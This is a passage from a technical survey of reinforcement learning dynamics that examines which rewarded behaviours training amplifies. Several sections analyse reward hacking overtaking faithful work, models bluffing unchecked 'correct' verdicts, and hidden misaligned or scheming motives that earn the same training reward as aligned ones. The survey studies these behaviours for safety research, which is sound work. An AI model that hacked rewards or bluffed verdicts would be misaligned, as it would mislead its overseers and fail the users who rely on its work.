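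Di Carlo and colleagues tested what training does when it starts on a known low-loss path. They connected image classifiers with paths along which the loss stayed low, but found that the loss curved more steeply to the sides in the middle than near the ends. This matters because training on small batches is noisy. Picture a level valley floor whose walls become steeper further along. Noise keeps knocking the weights a little way up the walls, where the gradient points partly towards the wider end of the valley. The average push along the valley is proportional to

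−(noise level) × (rate at which the steepness changes) / (steepness)

To measure this push, the researchers started models partway along a path and moved the weights back to the nearest point on it after every 15 ordinary training steps. The models drifted towards an endpoint, faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Near the end, they even moved towards slightly higher loss. Without the correction, they left the path. The methods used to find these paths may favour certain kinds of path, so other paths between the same models might behave differently.

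### Starts that cannot reach the optimum

For one kind of small network, part of the weight space is provably out of reach. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer. Consider a hidden neuron with incoming weights wᵢ and a single outgoing weight a. Doubling every wᵢ and halving a leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss does not change either. The same holds for any other positive factor, which forces the gradients to satisfy

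Σᵢ wᵢ(∂L/∂wᵢ) = a(∂L/∂a)

If training follows the gradient in extremely small steps, this equation keeps the following quantity constant:

c = Σᵢ wᵢ² − a²

When c is negative, a² can never be smaller than −c, so the outgoing weight a cannot pass through zero and keeps its sign for the whole run. With starting incoming weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a starting outgoing weight of 0.6, c is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. Training can reduce the outgoing weight to about 0.33 but never make it negative. If the outgoing weight starts at 0.4 instead, c is 0.09 and the sign can change.

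With m neurons of the fixed-sign kind and more than one input, the weights that keep every c at its starting value form 2^m separate pieces, and a training run cannot leave the piece it starts in. Many of these pieces contain the same networks with their neurons in a different order, so there are only m + 1 kinds of piece if neuron order is ignored.

Nurisso and colleagues demonstrated the trap by training a network with two hidden neurons to compute −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. When both outgoing weights were positive and unable to change sign, the network could never output a negative number, so it could not learn the task. When one of these weights could change sign, it did, and the network learned the task.

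They also trained networks with 256 hidden neurons to classify breast cancer data. The average test loss was 0.19 when all the neurons were free to change sign and 0.69, the same as guessing with equal probability, when all were fixed. The trap alone may not explain the higher loss, because a network that wide should still be able to learn if it starts with many outgoing weights of each sign.

This obstruction is unlikely to stop a large model. Standard initializations rarely produce fixed-sign neurons in wide networks, and starting with larger incoming than outgoing weights prevents them. The separation also disappears when the network has at least two inputs and two outputs, because a neuron's outgoing weights can then change direction without all being zero at once. Larger steps, weight decay and optimizers such as Adam do not keep c constant.

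### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have rarely checked for barriers between policies trained by reinforcement learning. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, say that most evidence for low-loss paths between independent models comes from classifiers. They add results for an image generator and a model that matches images with text, but not for a reinforcement learning policy. The language-model results above concern the loss on fixed text, which may behave differently from reward. In one of the few direct examples, Ahmed and colleagues found that reward dipped along the straight line between two solutions in a small grid world.

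*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues from connectivity that mixtures of an instruction-following model and a reasoning model should work well. But it defines a barrier in terms of loss, so the argument does not establish how reward changes between the two models.

When the question is whether training can reach a behaviour, the most useful pair to compare is the starting model and a version that already shows the behaviour. Each mixture of their weights needs enough sampled attempts to estimate its average reward and how often it shows the behaviour. Even if the reward rises all the way along the line from the starting model to the other, it may rise too slowly at first for training to make use of it.

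Sampling error can look like a valley. If nine mixtures all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 200 attempts, the lowest measured rate will average about 45%. Retesting the worst mixture with fresh attempts shows whether the dip is real.

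## Predicting which of several rewarded behaviours will win

A starting model often shows several behaviours that earn reward, with no valley or barrier blocking any of them. Training strengthens some faster than others. Which one wins depends on how often each behaviour appears at the start and how much reward it earns.

### Two behaviours with the same reward

In the one-situation softmax policy described earlier, exact gradients push action i's score θᵢ by pᵢ(rᵢ − J), where J is the average reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores. If actions 1 and 2 both earn r, then

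rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = (r − J)(p₁ − p₂)

As long as some other action earns less, r − J is positive and the more common action becomes even more common relative to the rarer one. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, found a quantity that makes the outcome easy to calculate. For any action, exp(−θᵢ) changes at the rate −(rᵢ − J)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θⱼ) over all actions. Two actions with equal rewards have the same rate, so

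exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂) = constant

Suppose the three actions start at 4%, 2% and 94%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Setting each starting score to the logarithm of its probability makes exp(−θ) equal to 25 for the first action and 50 for the second, and the gap of 25 never changes. The three scores also keep the same total throughout, which determines the rest of the run:

| Total success rate | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ratio |
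|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2 |
| 50% | 40.9% | 9.1% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 82.7% | 7.3% | 11 |
| 98% | 94.2% | 3.8% | 25 |

The second action is always right, but its probability peaks at about 10% and then falls. It falls because the first action's score rises faster, even though the second action's score never decreases. With more training, the first action's probability approaches 1, because exp(θ₁) grows without limit while exp(θ₂) cannot exceed 1/25.

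*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines this kind of collapse as probability concentrating on fewer correct solutions, not as correct solutions being removed. It calculates the effective number of solutions as the exponential of the entropy among successful attempts. In the example, that number falls from 1.89 to 1.18.

Barzdukas and colleagues found a result that fits this rule in a language model with a billion weights. They fine-tuned it to imitate a mixture of three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the demonstrations, respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 then rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, since both answer them. Afterwards the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, so that policy's lead over the 2026 policy had grown from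 3 to 1 in the demonstrations to at least 4 to 1. The 2026 policy was still available, since further training on questions labelled 2026, which only that policy answers, raised its share to 96%.

Many runs include a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Equally rewarded actions keep their starting ratio, but a strong penalty also lowers the success rate. In the example, the best policy is right 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1 and only 64% of the time with β = 0.3.

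*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward causes the collapse and that the penalty only opposes it, so its strength needs careful tuning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty can limit performance much more on some tasks than on others. With β = 0.3, a small model kept nearly all its diversity on the PantryPlan task and had a pass@8 of 82.5%. On a mathematical task, pass@8 was 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training.

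### A common behaviour against a better-paid one

With unequal rewards, a large enough head start can outweigh higher pay for a while. Geodesic illustrates this with a model that can do a task faithfully or use a reward hack, which earns the reward without doing the task. Faithful work solves 80% of problems and so earns 0.8 on average. The hack always earns 1. Faithful work gains on the hack whenever

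p(faithful) × (0.8 − J) > p(hack) × (1 − J)

When the average reward J is close to zero, faithful work only has to be 1.25 times as common as the hack. The required ratio rises to 3 when J reaches 0.7, and no ratio is enough once J reaches 0.8.

Suppose faithful work starts at 5%, the hack at 1% and attempts that earn nothing at 94%. With exact gradients, and time measured as before in steps multiplied by step size, the run goes as follows:

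| Time | Faithful | Hack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| 22 | 87% | 2.3% | 0.72 |
| 63 | 97% | 1.1% | 0.79 |
| 227 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 666 | 95% | 5.0% | 0.81 |
| 732 | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 749 | 19% | 80% | 0.96 |

For about 600 units of time, the average reward hardly changes, and a run stopped during this period would appear to have settled on faithful work. The hack then takes over in less than a tenth of the time already elapsed. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that rarely hack at the start follow the same sequence, while runs that start equally likely to hack or work faithfully go straight to the hack. When training uses sampled attempts instead of exact gradients, a few early hacks can make the switch happen sooner.

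A behaviour that is becoming rarer partway through a run may still be the one that earns the most. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. In this slower run, the best action first rose from 1% to about 3% as both good actions displaced the bad one. It then fell to about 0.4% as the second-best action took over, and recovered only later.

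### How much depends on the softmax

These long delays occur because the softmax gradient multiplies the update to each action's score by that action's probability. Natural gradient ascent rescales the update to account for how much each score affects the probabilities, so every score rises at a rate equal to its action's reward. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that equally rewarded actions then keep the same ratio of probabilities. Two such actions that start at 4% and 2% would end near 65% and 33% at the same 98% success rate, instead of the 94% and 4% reached with the ordinary gradient.

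The hacking example changes even more. Under the natural gradient, faithful work would peak at about 55% instead of 99%, and the hack would overtake it soon afterwards. The hack wins in the end under both rules, but only the ordinary gradient produces a long period of faithful work first. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes another option, the escort transform, which makes each probability proportional to the size of a score raised to a power. Training with this transform provably moves away quickly from policies in which one action has nearly all the probability.

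With shared weights and an optimizer that rescales the updates, a language model may not follow either rule closely.

### Bluffing against checkable work

In the examples so far, the reward for each behaviour is fixed. But a model can get better at a behaviour by practising it, which raises the reward it gets for that behaviour. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a case where this changes which behaviour wins.

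One example is a model that judges whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct" in the same way, because a program may pass every test and still contain a bug. The model receives a reward of b for answering "correct", which is not checked, r for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that the checker accepts, and nothing otherwise. It therefore always receives b if it calls a buggy program "correct".

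If the checker accepts a fraction p of the model's counterexamples, an honest attempt earns pr on average. In any GRPO group that contains both bluffs and attempts, the expected push favours the attempts when pr is greater than b. The simplest prediction is therefore that honesty survives if

p × r/b > 1

This leaves out the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Training on them also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, approximately and for small updates, a training step makes the model more honest on buggy programs exactly when

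p̃ × r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

The symbols have these meanings, with h standing for the probability that the model says "buggy" about a given program:

- p̃ is the checker's acceptance rate averaged over the buggy programs, each weighted by h(1 − h). A program counts most when the model is evenly split between the two verdicts, and not at all when it always gives the same one.
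- W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W_o the same sum over the correct programs.
- c is how much less "buggy" earns than "correct" on a correct program, on average.
- s measures how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the model's verdicts on the two kinds move independently, and 1 if both updates have the same effect.

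In the formula, training on the buggy programs pushes the model towards honesty with strength W_t(p̃r − b), which is negative if bluffing earns more reward, and training on the correct programs pushes it away from honesty with strength sW_oc. For one code model with 3 billion weights, W_o/W_t was 1.04, c was equal to b, and s was 0.89. κ was therefore about 0.92, so honesty should rise from the first step only if p̃r/b exceeds 1.92. Because p̃ was 0.67 and the plain rate p was 0.735, this means pr/b must exceed about 2.1.

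### Where honesty survived

Besides code, Bottman and Oblomkov used Datalog, a simple logic language, and had the model decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. They gave a reward of b for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, and r for answering "underivable" with a correct list of everything that does follow. When the goal does not follow, answering "derivable" is the bluff. The proofs had two or three levels (depth 2 and depth 3 below).

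The last task was grade-school maths, where the model could answer "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −λ. Adding λ to every payoff leaves the training signal unchanged and gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ, so the condition pr/b > 1 becomes λ < p/(1 − p). The starting model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the limit on λ was 2.34. After training with λ at four times that limit, the model answered "I don't know" to at least 99% of held-out problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

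Bottman and Oblomkov counted honesty as surviving if, at the end of training, the model gave the honest verdict (or, in the maths task, an answer) on at least 60% of the relevant test problems, and as collapsed if it did so on 20% or less. A sharpened model is one they had first trained by rewarding only valid proofs and lists.

| Starting model | p before training | Nearest pr/b where all runs collapsed | Nearest pr/b where all runs survived |
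|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, although some code runs were still recovering when training stopped. The prediction needed no fitted constants. Its precision is harder to judge, because several ranges are wide and most of their endpoints each come from a single run.

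In the collapsed depth-2 models, the problem was in the models' reports. Before reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the model's internal activations. After the collapse, the probe still ranked underivable problems below derivable ones 92–99% of the time. But the scores of the underivable problems had moved past its original cut-off, so it misclassified most of them, much as the model did.

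### Winning from just below the threshold

Some runs recovered from ratios slightly below 1. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with probability fixed at the starting model's p, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The two rewards therefore had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker's increased as the model improved.

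At pr/b = 0.95 on depth-2 Datalog, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68–85% after dropping to 6% in one of them. Honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. In the runs with the checker, its acceptance rate on new problems rose from 0.77 to 0.86–0.87, which raised pr/b, recalculated with the current rate, to 1.06–1.07. The rise was not mainly due to the model giving up on hard problems. Late in training, the runs' attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and choosing easier problems explained only about one of those points.

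Below the threshold, honest attempts become rarer but more successful. If their average reward exceeds b before they disappear, honesty recovers. Nine matched pairs of runs started below the threshold. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two were undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated this race, setting the constants from runs at ratios other than the ones they checked. At depth 2, the simulated chance of success was zero at pr/b = 0.80, where none of the three checked runs succeeded; between 15% and 59% at 0.93, where one of two did; and nearly 100% at 0.95, where all four did.

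Before the depth 3 runs at 0.92 finished, they recorded a prediction that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that all the lottery runs would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended 20–47% honest, compared with 0–0.2% for the lottery runs. This is stronger evidence than a fit to finished runs, but three failures would also be likely if the true chance of survival were somewhat higher than predicted.

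### The early dip and the ceiling

Runs with p̃r/b slightly above 1 often became less honest before they recovered, because κ starts high and then falls as the model settles its verdicts on the problems where the unchecked answer is right. For the depth-2 model, 1 + κ started at about 3.7, higher than any ratio tested. In five runs it fell to p̃r/b between steps 11 and 18, and honesty began to recover at steps 29–34. Part of the delay comes from the Adam optimizer, which averages recent gradients, so earlier gradients still have some effect on later updates.

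The dip was much deeper on code. With pr/b = 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder labelled 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, none at step 30 and 39% at step 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained it only on buggy programs, which sets κ to zero, it already labelled 92% of them buggy at step 10, but by step 30 it also labelled every correct program buggy.

Paying more for the honest verdict causes a similar problem once the ratio is too high. The push towards "buggy" then spreads to correct programs more strongly than they can resist it. This happens above

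p̃ × r/b = 1 + (W_o × c) / (s′ × W_t × b)

where s′ measures how strongly an update on a buggy program moves the verdict on a correct one, compared with an update on another correct program. For both code models, the ceiling was at a pr/b of about 2.15–2.2.

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy (Qwen, Phi) | Correct programs called correct (Qwen, Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66%, 65% | 80%, 74% |
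| 2 | 74%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 87% | 45%, 52% |

A designer who looked only at buggy programs would choose a ratio of 3 and get a model that rejects about half of all correct programs. Avoiding both the dip and the ceiling would require a ratio between about 2.1 and 2.2. In practice, a ratio of 2 worked reasonably well, despite a temporary dip.

### Paying generously, then cutting the pay

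The early dip makes honest attempts rare just when the model needs them to improve. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting training with a high ratio r/b. The designer can lower the ratio once p_t × r/b > 1 would hold at the lower value, where p_t is the model's current success rate.

Training the depth-2 model for 100 steps at pr/b = 3 raised its success rate to 0.866. The reward was then cut to a level that would have given the starting model a pr/b of 0.95 but gave the improved model 1.06. The improved model stayed 89–99% honest at every check for another 100 steps, whereas honesty in models trained at the lower reward from the beginning fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. When the first phase used the lottery instead, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the cut, honesty fell to 29% but recovered to 83%, so keeping p_t × r/b above 1 may be stricter than necessary.

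At depth 3, the generous phase was the sharpening described above. It raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, so the same reward gave a ratio of 1.07 instead of 0.92. In three runs, the sharpened model's honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%, while the unsharpened model's ended at 20–47%. All three runs started from the same sharpened model, which had also received 200 extra training steps. The comparison shows that the schedule can preserve honesty at a lower reward, but not that it is the best use of that much training.

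### Comparing the predictions

Both approaches predict that, with fixed success rates and enough training, the behaviour with the higher average reward wins. In Geodesic's example, faithful work succeeds 80% of the time and success earns the same reward as the hack, so pr/b is 0.8 and the hack eventually wins. The starting probabilities change only how long this takes. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the starting probabilities can change which behaviour wins, because an honest behaviour that disappears early cannot improve.

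The two also differ on speed. In Geodesic's model, a rare hack takes a long time to become common because it can grow only through its own rare successes. The depth-2 Datalog model began 99% honest, yet at pr/b = 0.80 it was only 1–2% honest after 40 steps. On derivable problems, the bluff gave the same verdict as the right answer, so training on those problems also made the bluff more common.

Changing the relative reward of the two behaviours is possible only if the checker can distinguish them. It can reward a valid counterexample more than an unsupported verdict, but a hack that passes the checker gets the same reward as honest success, so even perfect faithful work would only match the hack's reward.

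Geodesic's prediction could fail in larger models, which may discover new hacks or become better at faithful work during training. Geodesic uses the example to build intuition, not as evidence about language models. Experiments support Bottman and Oblomkov's condition, but only in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights and training runs of 30 to 200 steps. Their derivation also treats the verdict as a single choice at the start of an answer. This may not hold for models that reason at length before giving a verdict, because the same reasoning can affect both the verdict and the chance of finding a valid counterexample.

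The training method can also move the threshold. All these runs used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by it would lower the depth-2 model's threshold from a pr/b of about 1 to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

Predictions from the first push have a mixed record elsewhere. Bottman and Oblomkov cite one study in which the direction of the first push correctly predicted, in 33 of 39 runs, whether a way of auditing answers would suppress reward hacking. In another, forecasts made before training correctly ranked the effects of controlled changes to a reward model for the first 30 steps, but the actual order had reversed by step 200.

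## Tracing what earlier training leaves in place

Two policies can give the same answers to every training problem and still behave differently on problems that training never includes. One coding model might write correct programs to help the user, and another to pass the tests. If every training task comes with thorough tests, both earn full reward, and they differ only on tasks where the tests are missing or weak. Since their rewards are equal, which policy training produces depends largely on how common each was in the starting model. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes training as exploring both what a model does and why it does it, and notes that the reward specifies the reasons far less than the actions.

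### Hidden motives with identical training curves

Geodesic illustrates this with a policy that first draws one of three patterns of thought and then acts on it. The ineffective pattern usually fails. The aligned and misaligned patterns do equally well in training, but the misaligned one usually fails on new inputs. Each pattern has its own softmax score, and its reward is the average reward of the actions it leads to. Training therefore changes the probabilities of patterns in the same way as those of actions, and the more common of two equally rewarded patterns extends its lead.

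Suppose the earlier example, with starting probabilities of 4%, 2% and 94%, involves an aligned pattern that always succeeds, a misaligned one that succeeds only in training, and an ineffective one that never succeeds. In one run, the aligned pattern starts at 4% and the misaligned one at 2%. In a second run, these two shares are swapped, and the ineffective pattern starts at 94% in both. Training success is identical in the two runs at every step, rising from 6% to 98%. By then, success on new inputs is 94% in the first run and 4% in the second. An early check on new inputs could also mislead, because success on them initially rises in the second run too, from 2% to about 10%, before it falls.

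Starts that are not mirror images give slightly different curves. If the aligned and misaligned patterns have shares a and m, and s = a + m is the success rate, then

rate of change of s = (1 − s)² × (s² + a² + m²)

For a given success rate, a policy split evenly between patterns learns a quarter more slowly than one that uses a single pattern. That difference is too small for anyone to infer a model's motives from it in a real run. In Geodesic's simulations, three runs with different splits looked the same in training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern did well on new inputs.

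Perfect ties may be rare. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might sometimes lead a model to defect during training, which would give the honest motive a small advantage. That advantage could take a long time to matter. Suppose the ineffective pattern has disappeared, the aligned pattern is down to 4%, and the misaligned pattern fails on 5% of training problems. With exact gradients, the aligned pattern then takes about 300 units of time to recover to 50%. By comparison, the two runs that start at 6% success reach 98% in about 45 units.

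In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave two policies identical rewards and found that reinforcement learning could amplify the one that a large language model leaned towards at the start. The result did not reproduce on the Nemotron models.

### Policies built into a language model

Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether training selects whole policies by first training two policies into a model with a billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice questions, with each question labelled A or B. Half the answers began "I am Alice", followed by the correct choice for A questions and a refusal for B questions. The other half began "I am Bob" and followed the reverse pattern. The fine-tuned model used each name about half the time.

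Reinforcement learning on 480 A questions then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The two sets of questions were identical except for the label, so the drop on B questions was not due to lost knowledge. Training on B questions instead made the model answer as Bob and ruined its performance on A questions.

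Here the reward did differ between the policies, since Bob refuses A questions and earns nothing for them. The experiment shows that training can promote a whole policy, including behaviour that never affected the reward. A larger version with six labels and twenty policies, each answering three of the labels, gave the same result. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

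The pattern held for other models with up to 27 billion weights, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. It was weaker when one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. After training on B questions had selected the Chinese-reasoning policy, the model still sometimes reasoned in English on A questions and occasionally answered them correctly.

The year-label experiment described earlier comes closest to testing what happens when two policies earn equal reward. The more common policy kept its lead. A full test would also start with the 2026 policy ahead of the 2025 one and check whether the 2026 policy stays ahead. No policy in the mixture answered 2027 questions, and accuracy on those questions stayed at zero through both rounds of reinforcement learning.

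### What maze agents keep from their first goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how the effects of earlier training persist in agents whose whole training history they controlled. Each agent saw an image of an 8×8 maze containing an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps and used a single goal object.

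Brown and Young trained one agent on each of twelve goals, which combined three colours with four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents with two stages of training. They tested all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using every pair from a set of 24 objects that included a new colour and two new shapes. This gave 276 environments. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

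These choices were mostly consistent, though nothing in training required them to be. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, as in chess ratings, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Scores averaged over all objects with a given colour or shape showed that shape generally mattered more to the agents than colour. An agent trained only on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to other red objects. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. These agents all started from random weights, so their preferences probably reflect how easily the network picks up each feature.

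The second stage of training left much of the first in place:

- **Old goals persisted.** An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on red crosses did not.
- **Old goals blocked new ones.** An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. It valued red more instead.
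- **Order mattered when the goals shared a feature.** Reversing the two stages could then change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

Blocking happens because an agent that already heads for red objects will reach red crosses too, so it earns most of the new reward without learning anything about crosses. Some agents therefore showed no drop in reward when the goal changed. Anyone watching their reward would have concluded that they had adopted the new goal smoothly.

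### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences without simulating the network. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers and runs gradient training on those. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features as ones and zeros, and S is a table that sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. The probability of reaching the goal, rather than nothing, is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training raises this probability, with an entropy bonus of strength τ that stops the value at 1/τ. If a stage has no distractor object and runs to completion, it changes the starting numbers w₀ to

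w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

The bracket measures how far the goal's value is from its target. The update moves w to the nearest point where the new goal has the target value.

A simplified case shows how this produces all three effects. Let every feature be equally easy to learn and independent of the others, let all values start at zero, and set the target to 1. Each stage then divides the missing value equally between the goal's colour and its shape:

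| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, red is already worth 0.5 when the new stage begins, so training adds only the missing 0.5, split equally between red and the cross. Training on red crosses doesn't change the diamond's value. The finished agent values a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1, so it would prefer its old goal to its current one.

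With the fitted table S, features no longer share the value equally. Training from zero on a red cross gives about two thirds of the value to the cross and one third to red. Training on a red diamond gives slightly more to red than to the diamond, which matches the direction of the preferences Brown and Young measured.

They fitted the method's 57 constants to 298 agents, including 190 more whose training mazes also contained a distractor. They judged its predictions by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match:

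| Predictor | Divergence on held-out training histories | Divergence on two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using the whole training history clearly improves the predictions. Knowing the order of the stages adds little on held-out histories, where the gain is smaller than the standard error, and somewhat more when the method must extrapolate from one stage to two. Order therefore affects what these agents prefer, but explains only a small part of it.

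On the data used for fitting, the method picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79.0% when the calculation left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures are weaker evidence about new agents than the held-out divergences are. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and used one network design, one algorithm and one kind of task. They also suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals.

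### Persistence in language models

Language models give mixed evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the rates of alignment-relevant behaviours after demonstration training help predict the final model, but that reinforcement learning can change them dramatically. It predicts the change from two measurements at the start of reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and those attempts have an average advantage Ā, then in each batch

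gain in the behaviour's log-weight = constant × π × Ā

This is the push on an action from the softmax policy, applied to a whole class of attempts. A few dozen scored groups are enough to measure π and Ā, and one completed run is enough to determine the constant. A behaviour becomes more common if its average advantage is positive, becomes less common if it is negative, and stays near its earlier rate if it is close to zero.

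A behaviour that doesn't affect the reward can therefore stay constant or grow. If a model makes a joke equally often in successful and failed attempts, the joke has no average advantage and its rate should hardly change. The aligned and misaligned patterns in the toy model, by contrast, appear only in successful attempts. Both have a positive advantage as long as other attempts fail, so the larger one grows faster.

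OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found much weaker traces of earlier training than those in the mazes. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and the later stages. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on documents about aligned or misaligned AI, then put it through an imitation of OpenAI's usual later training. The documents affected behaviour in situations close to those they described. In chat tests further from those situations, both kinds of document led to similar alignment, somewhat above the baseline without midtraining. Neither kind made a measurable difference in tests of the model as an agent. In all these more distant tests, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents.

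The maze results don't necessarily conflict with this. Training a maze agent on a second goal did not push it to unlearn the first, but reinforcement learning on many varied tasks may reward or penalise much of what a model learned from the documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of changing a model's tendencies through its pretraining data.

### Staying close to the starting policy

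One account of which solution training prefers is that it tends to end near the starting policy. On-policy training, which learns only from the current policy's own attempts, can reinforce only answers that the policy already gives sometimes. KL divergence makes "near" precise. The divergence of a trained policy q from a starting policy p is

Σ q × ln(q/p)

summed over all answers. Among the policies that always succeed, the closest one keeps the starting policy's successful answers in their original proportions and drops the failures. Its divergence is ln(1/s), where s is the starting success rate.

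For a start of 4%, 2% and 94%, with the first two answers correct:

| Final policy | First answer | Second answer | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest successful policy | 67% | 33% | 2.81 |
| First answer only | 100% | 0% | 3.22 |
| Second answer only | 0% | 100% | 3.91 |

Fine-tuning on a very large sample of the starting model's own successes would lead to the first row. The ordinary softmax gradient approaches the second row because it widens the lead of the more common answer. Training this way ends fairly near the starting model, though not as near as possible. Training on outside demonstrations has no tendency to stay near it, because the demonstrations can all give the second answer.

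Brown and Young's method is a version of the same account, with distance measured in its ten numbers. Each stage makes the smallest change that gives the new goal its target value, and whatever that change does not affect remains. But a small change on the training problems can be a large change elsewhere. Bob's disappearance was a modest change on A questions, where Alice already gave half the answers, but it removed every correct answer to B questions.

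### Moving from simple policies to complex ones

Singular learning theory offers a different account, based on how complex each solution is. It studies Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it with data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It measures failure by regret, the best achievable average return minus the policy's own. The probability of a set of weights falls exponentially with its regret and with the number of episodes observed.

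For a small region around a locally best policy, the main result is the free energy formula:

F ≈ nG + λ ln n

Here n is the number of episodes, G is the policy's regret, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity. A region's probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest F dominates. The proof assumes that optimal policies almost always get the optimal return, as they do in a deterministic world.

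The coefficient λ describes how precisely the weights have to be set. For small ε, the volume of nearby weights whose regret is within ε of the policy's scales roughly as ε^λ. If regret rises as the square of the distance in k directions and stays flat in all others, λ is k/2. A policy that works over a broad range of weights therefore has a low λ and counts as simple, even if its behaviour looks complex.

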